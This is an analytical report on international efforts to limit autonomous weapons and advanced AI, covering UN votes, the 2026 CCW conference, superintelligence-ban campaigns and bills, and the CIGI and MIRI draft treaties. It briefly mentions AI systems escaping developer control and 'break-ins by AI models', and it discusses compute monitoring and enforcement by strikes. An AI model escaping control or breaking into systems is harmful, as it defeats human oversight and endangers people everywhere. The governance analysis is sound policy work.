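The Assembly cannot impose a treaty, but no single state can block its resolutions. Human Rights Watch says that any UN member can speak there, and that the debate can cover human rights and the spread of the weapons to new users. States that can block decisions in the Geneva expert group have a reason to prefer it, and one delegation objected in 2023 that the group was "the only and best forum" for the subject, according to the United Nations record.

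The table gives the final votes on the first three resolutions. The figures and names for 2023 come from Human Rights Watch, and those for later years come from the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* and its report on the 2025 session.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
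| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The important change is that the United States supported the first resolution, as Jiji Press' *U.N. General Assembly Adopts 1st Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reported, but opposed the third after Trump returned to office. China abstained every time. India opposed the resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024, and neither opposed nor abstained in 2025.

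Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, four of the five countries that have since left the landmine treaty, also abstained in 2024, as did Ukraine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* (2024). Many governments that worry about Russia do not want to give up a weapon that might help them against a larger army.

In the autumn of 2026 a fourth resolution won 163 votes in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such totals exaggerate support for a treaty because the resolutions ask for so little. The first requested a report. The second set up informal talks in New York that NGOs could join, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024). Ninety-six states attended the talks in May 2025. The third ordered no more of these talks and asked the Geneva group to finish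 its work "with a view to future negotiations". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called the omission of a treaty mandate "extremely disappointing".

Fewer states support firmer requests. By September 2026, a little over 70 states accepted the Geneva group's draft as a basis for negotiation, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In November, the campaign, which runs that research service, counted 98 states supporting a binding agreement. But Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 as either supporting one or being open to negotiating it.

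### The conference of November 2026

In 2023, Secretary-General Guterres and the president of the ICRC asked for a treaty by 2026, and they repeated the appeal in August 2026 (ICRC, 2026). The next month, the Geneva group agreed on a text that defines the weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At their review conference from 16 to 21 November, the CCW's 128 members could have turned that work into a mandate to negotiate, as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed.

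Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the members had to spend the week in informal session (Deen 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The fullest account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), which traces the wording almost hour by hour. The account is partisan, since Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty and was founded by Beatrice Fihn, a former leader of ICAN.

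The seven states had asked the conference to "negotiate" a binding "protocol". By Thursday evening, all the important parts of the text were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. A text shown at about two on Saturday morning still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

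The members will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, then decide whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, considered the outcome an achievement but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

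The Swiss can fairly say that the group's task is now to write an instrument, while its old mandate covered only the "elements" of one. But that is a small gain after twelve years, and the group got it by leaving open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law was enough. That same week, Trump and Xi reached their oral understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The US government was evidently willing to state that principle to China, but not to work with 126 other countries to make it law.

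### How one state can stop the rest

In the UN Security Council, a permanent member that wants to block a resolution has to vote against it in public. Objecting is easier under a consensus rule. A delegate can question the agenda, ask for brackets around a verb to mark it as not agreed, or say they lack instructions, as the head of the Russian delegation reportedly did in November. Because the chair needs every state's agreement, they keep softening the text until the least willing state stops objecting.

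Under the consensus rule, a state can block the agenda, then the mandate, then the text and finally its adoption. Since the November decision requires consensus, Russia or the United States can take part until 2028 and then refuse the result. The rule also hides who is responsible. The last objections in Løvold's account came from Russia, so the United States could let Russia reject wording that both disliked.

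There is still a good argument for the consensus rule, because it keeps the states that own the weapons in the negotiations, and a limit they accept is worth more than one they ignore. In 1995 the CCW banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had campaigned for the ban, and the United States, Russia and China all joined it. Consensus can therefore produce a pre-emptive ban when the great powers care little about the weapon, but they care a good deal about autonomous weapons.

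States that leave a consensus forum can move faster and agree on a clearer text. Canada's landmine process took 14 months from invitation to signature and produced a treaty with no exceptions. Norway used the same approach for cluster bombs after talks at the CCW stalled in 2006, and the resulting treaty opened for signature in Oslo two years later. But these states negotiate without the main military powers and the technical knowledge their officers bring. Those powers can also dismiss the treaty more easily because they took no part in writing it.

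Leaving the Geneva talks too early also loses allies. Some governments will support a treaty there, knowing they may never have to sign one, but would hesitate to join a separate process that Washington opposes. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that a new "Oslo Process" depends on what the next two years yield and on whether the pro-treaty majority has the will to move. Løvold thinks the Geneva talks can no longer produce binding rules. Waiting until 2028 would at least show the hesitant governments that everything else had been tried, but armies will be buying the weapons in the meantime.

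### Is a treaty without the main holders empty?

The three campaigns used similar methods, and in some cases the same people, on very different weapons.

| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in use, with visible victims? | Yes, about 2,000 casualties a month in the mid-1990s | Used in war only in 1945; tests made other victims | Some use, but victims are hard to attribute |
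| Military value | Modest for most armies, higher on Russia's borders | Central to the strategy of nine states | High and rising |
| Ease of verification | Fairly easy: mines stay in the ground and stocks can be counted | Difficult, but inspectors have decades of practice | Very difficult: software decides how the weapon works |
| Did non-members change their conduct? | Partly | Very little | No treaty yet |

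Sceptics have the stronger argument on nuclear weapons. Nine states own all of them and none has joined the treaty banning them, so the treaty cannot reduce the danger unless it changes opinion inside those states. Campaigners answer that a ban stigmatises the weapons, making them harder to buy, finance and eventually justify. The stigma has influenced at least one pension fund, but no state has reduced its nuclear arsenal because of it.

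The landmine ban was different because the great powers were not the main source of the harm. They held huge stocks, but the people being maimed lived in Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique. Those countries joined, gave up their own mines and received help with clearance. A treaty of willing states could therefore save lives even if the United States, Russia and China had changed nothing. In Finnemore and Sikkink's model of how norms spread, the critical states for landmines were the mined countries.

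Autonomous weapons are closer to nuclear weapons in military value. Russia, the United States, China, Israel and Turkey all develop them, and Ukraine urgently needs drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link. A ban that these countries reject would leave most production untouched. It could still stop members from buying the weapons or selling parts for them, and complicate joint operations between members and American forces, as the landmine ban did.

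Victims of autonomous weapons are also harder to identify than victims of landmines. A surgeon can recognise a mine injury, but a wound does not show whether a person or a program chose the target, and the wreckage of a drone may not show it either. A UN panel reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone able to attack without an operator had been active in Libya, but the panel did not establish whether the drone had killed anyone while working on its own.

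The same problem makes cheating easy. Landmine Monitor can send researchers to a minefield, and its reports have made up for the treaty's lack of an inspectorate. Checking compliance with a ban on autonomy would require access to a weapon's software and to records of each attack, and an army could switch on the forbidden mode with a software update. Campaigners can reduce the difficulty by asking for less. Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit systems that target people and systems that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. A ban on targeting people would be easier to explain and would leave armies free to use automatic defences against missiles.

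Judging by the landmine ban, such a treaty would need a government willing to invite the others, a ban simple enough to explain, independent monitors who can find breaches, and members whose own conduct causes much of the harm. The seven states that made the November proposal could send the invitations, and a narrow ban might be simple enough, but monitoring remains unsolved. Austria or New Zealand would give up little by signing, so it matters more whether countries that make or use the weapons and have no Security Council veto, such as Turkey, South Korea and Ukraine, would sign.

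## Can campaigners and middle powers set limits on advanced AI?

Campaigners who want limits on advanced AI are still looking for a government to lead treaty negotiations, as Canada did for the ban on landmines. In the meantime, they have collected signatures from famous people, written bills for sympathetic legislators and produced draft treaties that no state had requested.

### The red-lines deadline

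The campaign aimed most directly at diplomats is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two NGOs, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society (whose funders include Moskovitz and Tallinn), launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the co-chairs of the UN Panel, Bengio and Ressa.

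The organisers leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, offering only examples such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and forbidding systems that copy themselves without permission. This made the call easy to sign in both China and the United States, but a treaty conference would still have to settle which red lines to adopt. Non-binding red lines also have a poor record. UNESCO's member states, including China, called in 2021 for a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but any of them can ignore that call.

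With less than four weeks left, governments have no agreement and will almost certainly miss the deadline. The organisers had hoped that the UN Panel would describe red lines that inspectors could verify, and that the Geneva Dialogue would define them in an outcome document. But the panel's co-chairs stayed out of policy, and the dialogue produced only a summary by its chairs. The organisers' own timetable was also less ambitious than their demand. It had 2026 ending with either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers launching them, so even complete success would have produced talks rather than a treaty.

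The campaign did reach officials. It held six workshops in five countries in six months, with participants from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India and Japan, among others. The organisers report that the same six dangers, from AI help with weapons of mass destruction to harm to children, came up "independently" each time. But people who attend a workshop on red lines have usually read the existing proposals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than "independently" suggests. The organisers also count Vice President Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his administration's rejection of global governance.

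Pachocki has since gone further than most governments. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) reports that he proposed common limits on the capabilities of AI systems, which developers would agree not to exceed until they could understand and monitor the systems much better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Fauchet, an engineering professor, argues that voluntary limits reward developers who ignore them.

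### From a petition to a bill

The Future of Life Institute appealed to the public instead of diplomats. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, were among the first signatories when the statement appeared on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, was also among them. More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō.

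The mix of signatories makes it harder for politicians to dismiss the idea as partisan. But the statement is not addressed to any government, and it does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, but it had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

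ControlAI, a British non-profit, has taken a similar demand to legislators. Its *Campaign Statement* calls on governments to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that prohibits superintelligence. Its staff ask legislators for a meeting, explain the risk of extinction and invite them to sign. By March 2026 they had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

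An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counted 125 British parliamentarians who had signed by early May, after more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, about 6 per cent of the two houses, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. Nearly all the signatures came from the meetings, while over 10,000 emails from ControlAI's supporters brought in only five to ten.

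A bill is a better test of legislators' support than a signature, which commits them to very little. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would make developing superintelligence a crime in Britain, restrict the steps leading up to it and oblige the government to seek a global ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help.

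In Canada, ControlAI has given evidence to committees of both houses of parliament. More than 30 MPs and senators support its campaign there, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented an American bill two weeks after Sobel's. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It will lapse when that Congress ends in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. ControlAI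 gave many briefings in Washington, but that does not show that the group influenced the bill's text.

Both bills define superintelligence by what it could do to people. Sobel's covers systems able to put human authorities out of action, and the American one covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for either ability. Inspectors would need something they could measure before a system became dangerous, and private treaty drafters have tried to provide such a measure.

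### Two treaties without a sponsor

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes an AI treaty modelled on the UN climate convention. States would first sign a short framework treaty on aims and principles, then negotiate separate protocols containing the real duties. The first protocol would cover safety and sort AI systems into four tiers of risk. The lowest tier would need no international rules. Developers of systems in the second would need a licence that met common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the third, and nobody could build those in the fourth until they could be made safer.

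Governments would decide how much risk to tolerate, while scientists would judge how risky a given system was. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that figure for a reactor, but, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept, no one has a reliable way to estimate a comparable figure for a frontier model. An inspector therefore could not yet apply the tiers.

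Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes limiting the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which inspectors can count. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. That is a severe limit, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the legal maximum.

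The agreement would require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored site. The limit is 16 because anyone cheating with a small hidden cluster would be too slow to matter. Sixteen H100s would need two years at full speed, and perhaps four in practice, to reach 10²⁴ operations.

A limit on the computation used to train AI weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit could match one that would need 27 times as much computation today. They therefore want to restrict research into better training methods too, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea. Checking compliance would involve interviewing researchers and offering whistleblowers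 protection and asylum.

| | CIGI's framework convention | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Allow no AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to the world | Neither build superintelligence nor work towards it |
| Thresholds | Four tiers of risk, with no numbers yet | Approval above 10²² operations, ban above 10²⁴ |
| Verification | An international agency sets standards and monitors states; methods to follow | Monitored chips, inspectors on site, short-notice inspections, national intelligence |
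| Who decides | A council, through a globally representative process | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |
| Entry into force | A core group starts and all states should follow; no number of ratifications | The United States and China start and others join; no number in MIRI's summary |
| States outside | No access to the computing power for dangerous models | No AI chips, then sanctions, with force as a last resort |

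The CIGI draft would be easier to sign than the MIRI draft, but MIRI's would be easier to enforce if the great powers ever accepted it. Under MIRI's text, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each training run above the lower threshold, so either country could block the other's. The treaty's technical body could also ask for a copy of the finished model, a kind of access that Chatham House thinks China cannot accept.

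Neither draft convincingly explains how to deal with a great power that stays out. Denying chips and computing power to outsiders might restrain a small state, but the United States and China already have most of the world's supply. The MIRI team acknowledges that no agreement would be viable without both countries. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

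The last resort in MIRI's proposed treaty is sabotage or a military strike on the facilities of a state that is building superintelligence. Members would promise not to treat such a strike as aggression, but a state outside the treaty would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

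### What middle powers could withhold

If the great powers will not sign, campaigners can explore what other countries might do together. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which more than 50 organisations launched in 2026, has a programme for middle powers. Its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute, Omidyar, Bengio's research institute Mila and Project Liberty, which the American businessman Frank McCourt founded. The coalition therefore brings together donors who fear a catastrophe and donors who first focused on present harms. Its website describes the programme in one sentence, about coordinating strategies with countries beyond the United States and China, which is too little to judge it by.

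Middle powers are strongest in the supply of chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory. If these few suppliers stopped, every frontier developer would eventually run short of new hardware.

Using this power against the United States would be harder. The Netherlands has restricted sales of advanced chip-making machines to China, but in coordination with Washington. ASML's machines contain American components, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off the supply. Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence, and most states do not recognise it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept AI inspections as it accepts nuclear ones, through an arrangement involving the United States.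 Such an arrangement would not work for a treaty the United States opposed.

Markets offer a broader source of pressure, and the IDAIS scientists' *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* urges governments to use it. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which suggests that they will accept some conditions to keep European customers. Without needing a treaty or anyone's permission, governments could also buy AI jointly for hospitals and ministries and demand the same safety evidence from every bidder.

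Talent matters because MIRI estimates that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier AI research. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could apply directly to one of the leading developers. But its researchers can emigrate, and its American parent company would help them. Middle powers also have many votes in the UN General Assembly. As the nuclear ban showed, a majority there can open treaty negotiations but cannot bind a state that refuses the result.

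Chatham House is sceptical that middle powers want to use any of this. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's own rules for general-purpose models because they worried about competitiveness. The British government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment. A country that refuses a model goes without it, while the seller loses one customer among many, so each government would prefer that others refuse instead.

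The sceptics are right about how states behave now, but that could change if governments came to see frontier models as more dangerous than useful. Even then, most middle powers could offer only their markets and votes. The few with serious leverage are in the chip supply chain, and several of them rely on the United States for their security.

### A ban with sixty members

Suppose that sixty states, not including the United States or China, ban the training, sale and use of new models above MIRI's upper threshold. Sixty is just short of Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point. Suppose also that an American developer trains its models in Texas and earns a fifth of its revenue in those states.

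The company's next training run would go ahead, because Texas is outside the treaty. If a research office in a member state worked on the run, the company would have to close or move it. It could not sell the new model to members, but it could keep selling them its older ones. Losing part of the fifth of its revenue that comes from members would hurt, but the company would probably accept the loss if it believed that the next model would decide who led the industry.

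The treaty would also hurt its members. Their hospitals and companies would fall further behind with each new release, so members would be more tempted to leave every year. If a Chinese developer published a forbidden model for free download, members could punish a bank for using it but could hardly stop every student from doing the same.

The ban would still prevent a French or Korean company from building a frontier model at home, and a third country from quietly starting a national project to catch up. Members could test inspections in their own data centres and show whether chips can be counted without exposing trade secrets. If Washington or Beijing later decided to join, a working system would already be in place.

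The ban would not protect members from the danger that ControlAI and MIRI fear most. A system that escaped human control in Texas could attack computers in Nairobi or Oslo whether or not Kenya and Norway had signed. Countries with minefields could protect their own people by joining the landmine ban, but a country without frontier developers has no similar way to protect its people from AI.

The result would change if the sixty countries included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and the treaty forbade exports to anyone training above the limit. The developer could keep using the chips it had, but it would struggle to expand. This version of the treaty could slow American companies within a few years, and the US government would fight it harder than any other version. Recruiting one chip-making state may therefore help campaigners more than recruiting twenty other states.

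### Waiting for a crisis

History supports a milder version of Chatham House's view that durable rules may come only after a crisis. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted two conventions, on early warning of nuclear accidents and on emergency help. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed. Negotiators could start from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published on both subjects. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of the power stations themselves until 1994.

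After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed on the measures that experts had prepared and that placed little burden on them, but took longer to agree on a more burdensome one. Governments have also acted without a disaster when a limit required them to give up little, as when they banned blinding laser weapons. A ban on training frontier models would require them to give up a lot, so the claim that governments accept limits only after a crisis is more plausible for such a ban than for incident reporting.

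The thesis gives people drafting treaties a reason to start now. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that tested measures would make governments less likely to panic and adopt bad ones in a sudden AI crisis. But the right measures would depend on the crisis. After an AI-assisted epidemic, ministers would want controls on models that can design pathogens, while after a system escaped its developer, they would want a way to find and shut down every copy. In either case, short clauses that work separately would be more useful than a package of fifteen articles. Frightened ministers should not adopt provisions such as MIRI's article on military action without reading them.

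Drafters can revise the text of an agreement in a week, but a reliable method of monitoring chips takes longer to build. If countries are most likely to agree on limits during a crisis, donors have good reason to fund verification technology beforehand, along with yearly updates to the thresholds. MIRI's figures already need checking against newer training methods.

A crisis could also make agreement harder. If Washington blamed a Chinese model for an attack on its power grid, it might speed up its own programme and break off talks. Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a crisis at all, because the first system that could cause a catastrophe might leave nobody able to negotiate. They want training to stop before anyone builds such a system. On their view, a crisis helps only if it is small and comes early.

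MIRI thinks public pressure or better-informed leaders could move governments to act even without a disaster. It proposes to build up to the full agreement in stages, and the early ones include secure channels between senior American and Chinese officials responsible for AI and cybersecurity. The two governments agreed on their incident channel without a catastrophe, after a summer of break-ins by AI models.

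## Could donors found a global AI institution themselves?

In September 2024 Harris and Deb, who had counted American foundations' grants for AI, proposed that one or more philanthropists fund an Interim International AI Institution without waiting for governments. It would start work at once, and the donors would hand it to the UN within about three years. By contrast, Gates wants governments to create a global body for AI, and the people drafting treaties still need a state to sponsor their texts.

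### What Harris and Deb proposed

Harris and Deb start from the "pacing problem", which is that technology tends to change faster than governments can regulate it. Companies can also leave a country that regulates them, or threaten to. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of withdrawing from Europe, though he soon took it back. Governments also hesitate to restrict their own companies before others do the same. Harris and Deb conclude that governments need a central body to help them act together, but would take years to agree on one.

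Foundations could act sooner than governments because they don't need anyone's vote. Harris and Deb describe philanthropic wealth as "risk capital", money that can be spent quickly and with more tolerance for failure than a government has. They cite the UN's advisory body on AI, where donations let the work begin before member states had contributed. This example is weaker than they suggest, since only one of the body's listed donors was private.

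The institution's first job would be to help any legislature or regulator writing AI rules by supplying lawyers, engineers, translators and advice on getting a bill passed. It would also write a detailed licensing and registration standard for AI systems, so that a country could adopt one that others had already tested. Its staff would build tools to detect harmful systems, and write guidelines on testing models before release and disclosing training data.

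A second task would be to bring together the many bodies that write technical standards. For example, Harris and Deb wanted someone to connect a coalition led by Adobe with a separate effort in China, since both work on marking AI-generated content. The third would be public-interest AI, including research on climate and health, free courses, and a shared computing resource for researchers around the world.

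They wanted 50 to 60 experts to work full-time in one place for three years, and estimated the cost at tens of millions of dollars. They called the body "interim" because they accepted that it would need a democratic mandate in the long run. Its last duty would be to plan its succession, using a record of what had worked and failed.

Deb knew how foundations make decisions from his job at Omidyar Network, but the job also gave him a reason to think well of them. The paper calls for checks on the funders' power and for civil society to advise them, but does not specify who would appoint the director or sit on the board.

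The proposal only partly addresses the reason it gives for governments' hesitation. A shared draft law shows a minister what other countries might do, but gives no assurance that they will do it. American tax law is a more practical obstacle. Private foundations pay a penalty tax on money they earmark for lobbying, although the rules exempt technical advice that a legislature has requested in writing. The institution could therefore answer a legislature's written questions about a bill more easily than it could lobby for the bill to pass.

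### Does the budget add up?

Suppose each expert costs $250,000 a year, including salary, office and travel. Fifty to sixty experts would then cost $37.5 million to $45 million over three years. Engineers with offers from AI companies might cost more. At $400,000 a year each, the total would be $60 million to $72 million.

Estimates from Galdon Clavell and Magaard allow a rough check on these figures. They put the average budget of the national AI safety institutes at $10 million, with a few dozen staff. If that budget is yearly and a typical institute has 40 people, it spends $250,000 per employee a year.

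Donors could not afford the shared computing resource that Harris and Deb wanted. It would be a global version of the National AI Research Resource, a planned American scheme to give researchers access to computing power and data. In 2023 an official task force estimated that the American scheme alone would need $2.6 billion over six years. Another $20 million from donors would buy about 640 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 2025 prices, but would not cover the building, the network or the electricity. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of a similar type to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. Researchers could use a cluster of 640 to study existing models and train small ones, but it could not serve the world's universities.

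Harris and Deb also wanted AI companies to reserve some of their capacity for vetted researchers. Donors can only ask for this, since requiring it would take a law. Asking has had some success, as companies contributed computing power to the American scheme's pilot in 2024. But such gifts can make recipients dependent. Galdon Clavell and Magaard raise this worry about a $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026. They expect many health, education and farming projects to rely on one company's model, and ask what will happen when the subsidised access ends.

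### No donor and no UN AI office

No donor has publicly taken up the proposal, and no institution of that name exists. Foundations had the money. Humanity AI's $500 million pledge, made a year later, would have paid for the staff about ten times over. But a foundation would be responsible for an institution it founded, so it could not withdraw as easily as it can stop funding one of forty NGOs.

The paper's forecast about the UN was also wrong. UN officials had told Harris and Deb by email that a small team would grow into a full UN AI Office by the end of 2025. The advisory body recommended such an office, but states did not create one. At the start of 2025 the UN turned its technology envoy's office into an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which handles AI along with the rest of digital policy.

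The delay that Harris and Deb wanted to insure against therefore happened. If a donor had paid in the autumn of 2024, the institution would now be in its third year and looking for its new owner. The UN Panel does not recommend policy, so it would be a poor home for a team that advises on legislation. The Global Dialogue has no mandate after May 2027. The digital office could take the staff, but the UN is cutting spending, so the donors would probably have to keep paying for them.

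### Ted Turner's billion dollars

Harris and Deb's main precedent is the $1 billion that Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pledged to the UN in September 1997. The United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues in protest at what it considered the UN's inefficiency, and Turner first hoped to pay off that debt. But a private citizen cannot take over a member state's dues, so he instead created the United Nations Foundation, a separate charity that pays for UN projects in areas such as children's health and the environment.

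The UN kept some control over how its agencies used the money. It set up an office to deal with the foundation, and the Deputy Secretary-General chairs that office's advisory board. The UN and the foundation also have a joint committee. Harris and Deb suggest that their institution could pass to the UN by the same route. They also credit the foundation with bringing in hundreds of millions of dollars from other donors.

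The gift did not reduce the American debt. In 1999 Congress agreed to pay $926 million of it in stages if the UN met certain conditions, including a cut in the American share of its budget. Other states accepted a lower American share in December 2000, but they had already planned their spending for 2001, which left a gap of $34 million. Turner covered the gap with a gift made through the US government. This much smaller gift is better evidence that a donor can help states act faster, because it removed an obstacle to a deal that governments had nearly finished.

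Turner promised to pay the $1 billion in Time Warner shares over ten years. The shares lost most of their value after the company merged with AOL in 2001, and he took longer to pay than planned. Pledges of OpenAI or Anthropic shares carry the same risk.

### The nuclear fuel bank

Turner also co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the American NGO behind a second precedent. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also make material for bombs. A country with a guaranteed supply of fuel has less reason to build its own enrichment plant. In September 2006 the NGO offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to start a fuel reserve, provided that within two years the agency approved the reserve and states added $100 million in money or uranium.

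States took longer than that, and the NGO extended its deadline. The United States gave nearly $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 completed the match. Several developing countries suspected that the bank would become an excuse to deny them enrichment technology. The agency's board approved the bank in December 2010, by 28 votes to none with six abstentions.

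Kazakhstan signed the agreement to host the bank in August 2015 and opened the storage site two years later. The first fuel arrived in October 2019, thirteen years after Buffett's pledge. Russia had set up a similar reserve on its own territory, at Angarsk in Siberia, by the end of 2010, so one determined state finished about nine years before a donor working with many states.

The IAEA's bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for one full load of a large reactor. No country is known to have drawn on it. An emergency reserve can be useful even if nobody needs it, but there is little evidence that this one has persuaded any government to give up enrichment.

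Turner's and Buffett's money went to organisations that states had founded decades earlier. The IAEA already had a board to approve the fuel bank, officials to buy the fuel and member states it could ask for money. Harris and Deb's institution would have started with none of these.

An AI donor could copy Buffett's condition and offer, say, $40 million if ten governments matched it. The governments would then have a stake in keeping the institution going. But the donor would have to wait for them, and avoiding that wait was the main argument for using private money.

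### Current AI

The nearest thing to a donor-founded institution for AI is Current AI, which governments, companies and foundations launched together at the Paris summit in February 2025. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations, and AI Collaborative. Kahn's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reports that AI Collaborative belongs to Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Nine countries also joined as partners, including Germany, Kenya and Chile, but not the United States or China.

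Current AI funds and builds public alternatives to commercial AI and has no role in regulating it. Its founder, Martin Tisné, told Kahn that the main shortage is data, not computing power. Governments hold useful datasets that the public cannot easily access, and could create others that no company would. Current AI therefore planned to pay for datasets, small models for particular tasks, open software, and ways to audit AI systems. This work falls mostly under the third of Harris and Deb's three tasks.

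The partners announced $400 million in commitments at the launch and aimed for $2.5 billion over five years. Seventeen months later, in July 2026, commitments were still only a little over $400 million, including €100 million from France, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* (2026). Neither the launch announcement nor The Next Web gives how much the partners have paid in.

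Turning the pledges into an organisation took more than a year. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May 2025 and advertised for its first chief executive in July. It hired Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla. It made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. Four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon received $3.2 million, less than 1 per cent of the commitments. When asked whether so little money could make a difference, Bdeir replied that "scale is not always the measure". One of the funded projects is collecting data in more than 50 African languages.

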